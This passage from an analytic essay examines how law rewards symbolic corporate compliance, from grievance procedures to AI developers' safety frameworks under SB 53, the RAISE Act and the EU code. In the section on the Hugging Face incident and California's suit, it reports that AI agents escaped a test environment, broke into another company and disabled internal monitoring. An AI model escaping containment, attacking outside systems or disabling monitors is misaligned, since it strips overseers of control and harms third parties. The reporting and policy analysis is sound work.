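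It is harder to tell whether deference changed the result. A judge who has decided for the employer on other grounds can mention the grievance procedure to make the opinion look better. Krieger and colleagues reply that the association between deference and the result held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and that it also held in 450 opinions on employers' motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in cases of intentional discrimination. Judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee on these motions, so they would be unlikely to do so deliberately. But the analysis did not measure the strength of the evidence, and the same judge may cite a procedure more readily when the employee has a weak case.

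The researchers add that their argument doesn't depend on causation, and this point is more convincing. Employers read the opinions, and if companies with a policy win and the judge cites the policy, other companies will conclude that a policy protects them, whatever the actual reason for the ruling.

### Faragher, Ellerth and Kolstad

The Supreme Court at first resisted the idea that having a policy was enough to protect an employer from liability. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), it rejected a bank's argument that it could not be liable for a supervisor's sexual harassment because the employee had not used its grievance procedure. The Court did so partly because the procedure apparently required her to complain first to the supervisor himself.

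Twelve years later, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Court made complaint procedures part of harassment law. An employer is normally liable when a supervisor creates a hostile environment. But if the supervisor has not taken a tangible step such as firing or demoting the employee, the employer can now defend itself by showing both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. A policy with a complaint procedure is the obvious evidence of reasonable care, though it is not strictly required. The Court said that proof of an employee's unreasonable failure to use the procedure would normally satisfy the second requirement.

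*Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999) extended the same reasoning to punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer rather than compensate the victim. An employer does not owe them for a manager's discriminatory decision if the decision went against the employer's good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII. A written policy is again the easiest evidence of good faith to produce, though the Court did not say that it proves good faith.

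Dobbin says that judges can now ignore evidence of widespread harassment, look for a grievance procedure, "and check the box". This describes *Leopold* fairly, but the Supreme Court did not decide *Faragher* that way. Boca Raton lost that case despite having a policy against harassment, because the city had never distributed the policy to its beach lifeguards, including Beth Ann Faragher, and the policy did not assure them that they could bypass a harassing supervisor. The doctrine thus allowed judges to ask whether a procedure worked, but *Leopold* shows how a lower court could skip that question two years later. Neither part of the defense requires evidence that complaint procedures generally reduce harassment, and outcome studies give some reason to doubt that they do.

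### Credit for compliance programs and privacy assessments

Criminal law similarly reduces fines for companies with effective compliance programs. Under the sentencing guidelines for organizations, in force since 1991, a convicted company starts with a culpability score of five points. Aggravating facts add points, and an effective compliance and ethics program subtracts three. At five points, the fine is one to two times a base amount that reflects the offense; at two points, it is 0.4 to 0.8 times that amount. For a company with a base amount of $10 million, going from five points to two would lower the fine from between $10 million and $20 million to between $4 million and $8 million.

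The guidelines reserve the reduction for "effective" compliance programs, and judges have almost never found that a convicted company had one. In 2022, the US Sentencing Commission reported that 11 of the nearly 5,000 organizations sentenced in thirty years had received the reduction. This is weaker evidence against deference than it appears, because a company that reaches sentencing has already failed to persuade a prosecutor, and prosecutors consider compliance programs when they decide whether to charge a company or settle with it. Any deference is more likely at that earlier stage, where there is often no written opinion for a researcher to code.

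In fields as different as environmental, securities and health care law, American law reduced or removed a company's liability if it had "effective" internal compliance structures. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) argued that there was little evidence such structures reduced misconduct, and that they might largely be window dressing. A court or agency that cannot tell a working program from a cosmetic one has to reward both, and the cosmetic one costs less. Krawiec's evidence gives more reason to doubt the average program than to conclude that programs never work, since companies with the most misconduct also have the most reason to adopt one.

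According to *Let's Talk* (2019), financial regulation has the features that Edelman thought produced symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the rules. Dobbin gives the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Corporations responded with ethics codes that regulators endorsed. Consultants drafted many of these codes from a common template, with no effective way to enforce them.

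In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman argued that the same process was under way in privacy law, where companies were meeting broad duties to protect personal data with policies, training, impact assessments and privacy officers, and regulators were coming to accept these measures as compliance. Software vendors had joined lawyers and consultants in interpreting the law. A vendor that sells a tool for completing impact assessments has to decide what a complete assessment contains, and its customers may never read the statute.

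Facebook's case shows that an outside check can go badly wrong. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that became final in 2012, the company had to run a comprehensive privacy program and have an independent professional assess it every two years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed the program for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. In December 2015, Facebook had learned from a newspaper that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the data might have covered 87 million people. The researcher's app had gathered most of it in 2014, during the previous assessment period, and Facebook's program had passed that assessment too.

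The settlement required the assessors to say whether Facebook's privacy controls operated effectively, so they did more than check that it had a privacy office. But they tested controls that Facebook itself had identified, and they could rely heavily on what its managers told them. A control can work as described and still fail to cover the route by which the data escaped, which is means–ends decoupling certified by an outside assessor. The FTC received these reports and took no public action until the press revealed the scale of the problem in 2018.

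The FTC's next order, in 2019, came with a $5 billion penalty and seems to have drawn on this experience. It required assessors to gather facts and run tests themselves, and barred them from relying primarily on management's statements. The FTC already had to approve the choice of assessor, and the new order also let it remove one.

### Officials who ask whether the program works

Some officials had begun to look beyond the documents before that. In 2017, the US Justice Department's fraud section published *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, a list of questions for prosecutors that has since been revised several times. Later versions group the questions by whether the program is well designed, has the resources and power to function, and works in practice. One question is whether the company ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected. That comes close to the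 test for substantive governance, since prosecutors are looking for a decision that would have been different without the program. Since September 2024, the list has also included questions about how a company manages the risks of the AI it uses.

A list of questions can become a new template, and law firms published guides to answering this one. A company can keep a file of modified deals as easily as a file of policies, and it can choose which deals to include. The questions are still harder to satisfy with documents alone, because a prosecutor can interview the people who made a deal and compare their accounts.

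Most large American corporations are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the business. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system to bring them information about legal compliance, and that only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable. For the next two decades, almost any reporting system was enough to avoid liability. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders sued the directors of a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the bank had a compliance department and the board had received its reports.

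In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, go forward. Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to pass the warnings on. Blue Bell's lawyers pointed to its manuals and government inspections. The court held that nominal compliance with food regulations did not show that the board was monitoring safety.

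*Marchand* only partly guards against symbolic compliance. The claim against Blue Bell's directors survived because they allegedly lacked an oversight structure, so the obvious lesson for other boards was to create one. The directors of an AI company with a safety committee, regular meetings and full minutes would have a good answer to such a claim, even if the committee had never affected a release. *Clovis Oncology*, decided by the Court of Chancery a few months later, went further. The court allowed a claim against a board that had a system for overseeing a drug trial but allegedly ignored reports that managers were departing from the trial's rules for counting successes. Both rulings only let the suits proceed, without deciding whether the directors had failed in their duty.

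In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan supplied the strongest evidence that an office created under vague rules can gain real influence. They interviewed chief privacy officers at companies regarded as leaders in the field. Several of the officers had access to top management and had placed privacy staff inside business units, where they could affect products early. The law's vagueness had helped them. The FTC enforced a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices and might object to something it had previously tolerated, so the officers could tell executives that following the letter of the current rules was not safe. Data breach disclosure laws also gave them a steady supply of frightening examples.

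In Edelman's theory, ambiguity in a law lets companies take over its meaning. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed used ambiguity to get their companies to do more than the law clearly required. The difference may be the regulator. Employers could learn from published opinions that a grievance procedure was usually enough, while the privacy officers faced an agency that had not said what would be enough. But these officers and their companies were among the best regarded, and the officers were describing their own influence. When Waldman interviewed engineers and others who built technology products for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), they reported that little of this ambition reached the design work.

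### Whether deference can be reasonable

A judge in a discrimination case usually has to decide what a manager was thinking, which nobody can observe. Courts have long presumed that businesses act rationally and that discrimination is an aberration. Krieger and colleagues suggest that formal personnel systems then work as a mental shortcut, because a company that has them seems rational and therefore unlikely to discriminate. Most federal judges have also held leadership posts in organizations or represented large ones as lawyers, so the systems look familiar. Other people make similar judgments. In experiments by the psychologist Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues, white people and men who read that a company had diversity structures thought it treated minorities and women more fairly, even when they had also read facts that indicated unfair treatment.

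A structure is evidence that an employer is fair only if fair employers are more likely to have it than unfair ones. Suppose that 40 percent of fair employers and 10 percent of discriminatory ones have a grievance procedure. Finding one then multiplies the odds that an employer is fair by four. If the procedure spreads until 95 percent of fair employers and 90 percent of discriminatory ones have it, finding one multiplies the odds by less than 1.06, which gives a judge almost no evidence of fairness. Similarly, early adopters of the incentive plans Westphal and Zajac studied were more likely than late adopters to use them as intended. Yet federal judges deferred more to personnel structures as the structures became more common, although this reasoning implies they should have deferred less.

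The absence of a procedure is still informative. In the second case, an employer without one is twice as likely to be discriminatory as the starting odds would suggest. So the Delaware court had reason to take Blue Bell's lack of a food safety committee seriously, even though if another company had such a committee, that would prove little.

The better argument for giving companies credit is that it encourages them to try to prevent harm. Lawsuits come after something has gone wrong, so a court that rewarded only programs with perfect results would never reward any. Jennifer Arlen, a legal scholar, pointed out in 1994 that a company that is liable for every offense it uncovers may prefer not to look. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Kolstad*, worrying that punishing employers despite their good-faith efforts would discourage such efforts. But the incentive disappears if a company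 gets the same credit for a procedure that its employees are afraid to use.

Judges can demand more of a program without measuring its results. When harm is rare or hidden, the results may be uninformative anyway, but a court can still examine how the program handled particular decisions. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said it had refused to promote a woman because she was married to another employee and its anti-nepotism policy barred the promotion. The woman won after the judge read the policy and found that the promotion would not have violated it. The company had also often ignored the policy when the applicant was a man whose wife worked there, and had not mentioned it to the plaintiff until she filed her complaint.

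## How AI laws rely on companies' own safety frameworks

AI safety frameworks went from one company's voluntary policy to a legal requirement in two years. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and in September 2025 California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to have a policy of this kind. By comparison, grievance procedures took about three decades to go from personnel managers' advice to a defense the Supreme Court recognized.

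### From voluntary policy to law

Anthropic's policy was the first of its type, though OpenAI credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with first proposing such policies. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's. Governments then encouraged more companies to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and 4 more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one.

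California's legislature first tried to require more than a safety framework. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) recounts. In 2025 the legislature turned to SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened that bill too.

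New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act has no such ban.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can do so, and its central requirement is a safety and security framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American state bills and international rules had converged on the same few measures, starting with writing and publishing a framework.

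### Having a framework, following it and being safe

A law can require a developer to have a safety framework, to follow its framework, or to achieve a safety result, such as keeping a risk below a certain level. A developer can satisfy a duty to have a framework by writing a document. A duty to follow the framework makes policy–practice decoupling illegal, in which the developer doesn't do what its framework says. Only a duty to achieve a result addresses means–ends decoupling, in which the developer follows its framework but the model is still dangerous.

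SB 53 imposes the first two duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally.

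However, the law does not set any of those thresholds or safeguards. Suppose a framework says that staff will test whether each model can help with biological weapons and that the chief executive will then weigh the results. If they do both and the chief executive releases a dangerous model, the developer has still followed its framework. The legislature's findings mention that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections never require due care.

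The law also requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, the developer must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. But no agency approves the framework or routinely checks whether the developer follows it. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, both of which are exempt from public records requests. Beyond these reports, enforcement depends on the Attorney General learning of a violation, perhaps from an employee, since the law protects some whistleblowers.

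| Law | What developers publish | What they must follow | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, changes with reasons, a report on each new model | Their own framework | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same | Their own framework | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
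| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The Act's duty to assess and mitigate risk; signatories also follow their own framework | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. New York's new office may be a larger difference, because it could develop expertise that a prosecutor's office lacks.

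The EU comes closest to requiring developers to achieve a result. Under the code, a developer sets in advance the level of risk it will accept, and may proceed with a model only if the risk stays within that level. The developer chooses the level, but it must send its full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which can demand information, run its own evaluation of the model and require changes. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so each must show in some other way that it meets the obligations covered by the parts it didn't sign. The Commission can take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, much as American sentencing guidelines give credit for a compliance program.

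Texas went further and made a recognized risk management standard part of a defense. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. One defense protects a company that discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with the AI risk management guidance of NIST, the federal standards agency, or with another recognized framework. Written policies alone are therefore not enough. However, NIST wrote its guidance for voluntary use and included few requirements that a company could clearly fail. To decide what counts as substantial compliance, a court may well look at what other companies do. Courts came to accept grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment in the same way.

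### One company, two frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have each separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU code, and OpenAI plans to use its voluntary Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

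SB 53 penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If that phrase covers only the document the developer designates as its framework, a company can break or rewrite its voluntary policy without that penalty. It is unclear whether a court would read the law so narrowly. OpenAI's statutory framework refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases, so a court might treat at least that appendix as binding. The law's ban on misleading statements also applies to anything a developer tells the public about managing catastrophic risk, in any document.

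In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments, which the group considered legally binding under SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI maintained that it had complied with the law. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework three months later, so anyone who makes a similar allegation now will first have to show that the broken commitment is in the document that the law covers.

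That same month, Anthropic removed the strongest promise from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Versions before 3.0 had implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and that the old rule gave it a reason not to admit when a model had crossed a threshold. GovAI largely accepted this, partly because an escape clause had always made the promise conditional, but worried that other developers would use the change to excuse weakening their own policies.

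A company's statutory framework sometimes covers risks that its voluntary one omits. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary framework dropped its references to cyber operations, but the company's statutory framework covers cyber offense because SB 53 counts some cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks a developer must manage. OpenAI's statutory framework includes harmful manipulation, which the EU code lists as a systemic risk but OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework does not track.

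Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework that the law enforces. If a company could be penalized for missing any goal it had announced, it would announce fewer goals, and its researchers would need a lawyer's approval to try a new threshold. A separate voluntary policy lets them be ambitious and change course quickly. But this argument depends on the company keeping promises that nobody can enforce, and the separation means that the law mostly binds the company to the promises its lawyers were most comfortable making.

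OpenAI's lawyers have considerable control over its statutory framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer and several others can propose updates, but the legal function runs the process. Its role includes "determining which updates are required" to keep the document state-of-the-art and adequate for its purpose. It also chooses the factors that OpenAI considers in the annual assessment of the framework, such as changes in regulation, model capabilities and industry practice. This division of labor is sensible if the purpose is to comply with statutes, but people who test models should judge whether a framework is technically state-of-the-art, and lawyers have a professional reason to prefer wording that would be hard to violate.

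Much of the wording in OpenAI's safety framework leaves room for discretion. OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts and applies mitigations "as appropriate". It commits firmly not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the framework gives no measure of acceptable risk beyond broad descriptions of risk tiers. There are no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Test results inform that judgment, but a model that reaches the score associated with a threshold has not necessarily crossed it.

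OpenAI has good reasons to leave room for judgment. Tests of dangerous capabilities are unreliable, and a fixed cutoff score might let through a model that underperformed during testing. OpenAI therefore treats a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. But this discretion means that, for the most important decisions, the duty to follow the framework requires little more than deliberation. An outsider could show that OpenAI never made a holistic judgment, but could hardly ever show that the judgment it made violated the framework.

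### The Hugging Face incident and California's suit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face over the internet. OpenAI has said it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The law's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody therefore does not qualify. OpenAI's statutory framework would not have covered the incident either, since it applies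 mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases".

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. An example might be OpenAI's discovery, reported in October 2026, that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But the deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did, when deciding whether to file a report.

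California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents for weeks before the attack, and that the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

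Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up profits from the conduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Each penalty would be far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, and the total would depend on how many violations the court counted.

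OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Most of the reply concerns OpenAI's actions after the attack, but the allegation about internal policies is about its earlier conduct.

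If Bonta proves that allegation, a company's internal policy will have had legal force even though no statute required the company to follow it. The legal wrong would be the gap between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. This partly solves the problem of paired documents, because a voluntary promise can mislead people as easily as a statutory one. However, a company can avoid the charge by promising less instead of doing more.

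Private groups are trying a similar route. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General recover its penalties, but four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the unfair competition law in November 2026. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than damages and cites incidents in which the companies' models allegedly acted outside human control.

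The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly including material on their safeguards. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, the same broad power that gave chief privacy officers more influence.

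### Legal endogeneity or borrowed expertise

In Edelman's theory, the law accepts an industry's structures only at the end of a long process, but legislatures openly adopted AI companies' safety frameworks at the start. In SB 53's findings, the legislature credits the major developers with making frameworks "an industry best practice". The law requires each framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so if the leading companies all relax their practices, the benchmark weakens too.

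At least one company wanted the law to accept even more of what it was already doing. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have written deference into the statute, because signing would have counted as compliance whatever the developer did afterwards. The legislature passed a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own only if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal rule and breaks it also violates California law.

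One argument for basing the laws on companies' frameworks is that outsiders knew little about the most capable models, because developers had run most of the tests on them. A legislature that wrote its own thresholds in 2023 would also have had trouble keeping them current. By August 2026, even OpenAI considered the April 2025 version of its framework out of date. The laws also went beyond some companies' voluntary policies, for instance by requiring developers in the EU to address manipulation and by adding penalties for breaking a framework. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for ignoring its framework, whereas an employer under Title VII did not owe a fine simply for ignoring its own grievance procedure.

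This is a good reason to start with the companies' frameworks, but a poor reason to let companies decide their content indefinitely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), a nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It described the frameworks as still having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The index can't show whether the laws encouraged vague drafting, because many frameworks were vague before any law applied to them.

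Whether this process counts as legal endogeneity depends largely on what regulators do next. Federal judges deferred more to grievance procedures over time, but California has recently moved the other way. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, a state report advised by experts recommended that California, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations, which are not law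 and also include mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment and a state power to order an emergency shutdown.

Outside auditors may still rely on the companies' definitions. Xinhua reports that both September laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks a developer's controls against the developer's own framework could repeat PricewaterhouseCoopers' mistake at Facebook. The registry is not due until January 2029.

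OpenAI supported both bills. It also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It had already asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. These requests might reflect what the company learned from the Hugging Face incident, a wish to help write the next law before others did, or both. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, a definition Constantin calls narrow. The definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, but would not obviously include an agent that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI.

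## When procedures are followed and the goal is still missed

A law that makes an AI developer follow its own framework does good only if the framework's procedures reduce the danger. Companies in older industries have put great effort into procedures that did not achieve their goal. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nestlé set up a system to monitor its cocoa supply chain for child labor and help the children it found, and trained local people to run it. Many years later, child labor on the farms had not fallen substantially.

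Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell named this kind of failure means–ends decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They expected it to become more common because outsiders increasingly demand proof that organizations do what their policies say. A company can fairly easily count the employees who finished a compliance course or called a hotline, but it will have much more trouble showing that the course or the hotline prevented misconduct. Closer monitoring therefore favors policies that people visibly carry out, whether or not those policies work.

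According to Bromley and Powell, organizations that monitor work whose results are hard to see develop more complicated internal structures, keep reforming themselves, and often divert resources from their main goals. If nobody can show whether the current procedure works, there is always a case for trying another, which would explain the repeated reforms.

### The two factors in a policy's effect

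A simple product separates the two kinds of decoupling:

effect of a policy = share of cases in which people carry it out × effect where they carry it out

Suppose a hospital rule prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 operations when staff follow it, but they follow it in only 20 percent of operations. The rule then prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 operations overall. A weaker rule that staff always follow, and that prevents 2 deaths per 1,000, has the same total effect. Enforcement could multiply the first rule's benefit by five, but it would not increase the second's because staff already follow that rule every time. Policy–practice decoupling pushes the compliance rate toward zero, and means–ends decoupling pushes the benefit of compliance toward zero. If following a rule does harm, stricter enforcement increases the harm.

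A policy can have effects even where people ignore it, contrary to what the formula assumes. The unused incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied did damage by preventing other reforms. The formula also requires a definition of "carried out", which is the main difficulty in practice.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as the patient's identity and the sponge count. Staff confirm them aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths fell by almost half when the checklist was tested in eight hospitals in eight countries, including a rural hospital in Tanzania. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide program within weeks.

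A much larger test followed in the Canadian province of Ontario, where from July 2010 the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
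|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65%, not statistically significant |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82%, not statistically significant |
| Evidence that staff did the steps | All six steps that the researchers tracked: 34.2% of patients, rising to 56.7% | Hospitals' own reports of checklist use: 92% at first, then at least 98% |

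If the reported compliance is accurate, Ontario is a clear case of means–ends decoupling, with a first factor close to one and a second close to zero. But the hospitals reported their own compliance, and an operating-room nurse often decided whether a team had completed the checklist. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought compliance near 100 percent was unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 percent of operations.

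The formula gives a rough idea of how much poor compliance could explain. Deaths fell by about 47 percent in the eight hospitals and by about 8 percent in Ontario. If a properly used checklist cuts deaths by 47 percent and a carelessly used one does nothing, Ontario's teams used it properly in about 18 percent of operations. But the Ontario estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval extends to a 20 percent reduction, which would mean proper use in about 43 percent of operations, close to the Dutch figure. Careless box-ticking could therefore explain the difference between the two studies, but only if the true reduction in Ontario was near the top of that interval.

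The 47 percent may also be too high. At one of the eight hospitals, staff already did all six tracked steps for 94 percent of patients, and that figure did not change. Complications there still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent, so those steps cannot explain the drop. The cause could have been the team briefings that the checklist introduced, which the researchers could not measure. It could also have been chance, or the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the room did not explain the improvement, but teams without one could still have known about the study.

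Conditions also differed between the two studies. Each of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study had a local project leader, administrative support and a visit from the researchers. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some educational program, but the province did not require formal team training. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since about 60 percent had outpatient procedures, compared with about 10 percent in the 2009 study. Even so, Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among inpatients or emergency patients, and they had enough data to detect a drop as large as the one in 2009.

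Neither study assigned the checklist at random, and together they do not show which factor was low in Ontario. An official who looked only at reported compliance would have seen a success regardless.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Military, nuclear and rail organizations have used safety cases for years, and OpenAI began to adopt them for its largest training runs in 2026. The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On September 2, 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and the aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

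Producing a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have led the Royal Air Force to find the fire risk and prevent the loss of XV230. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

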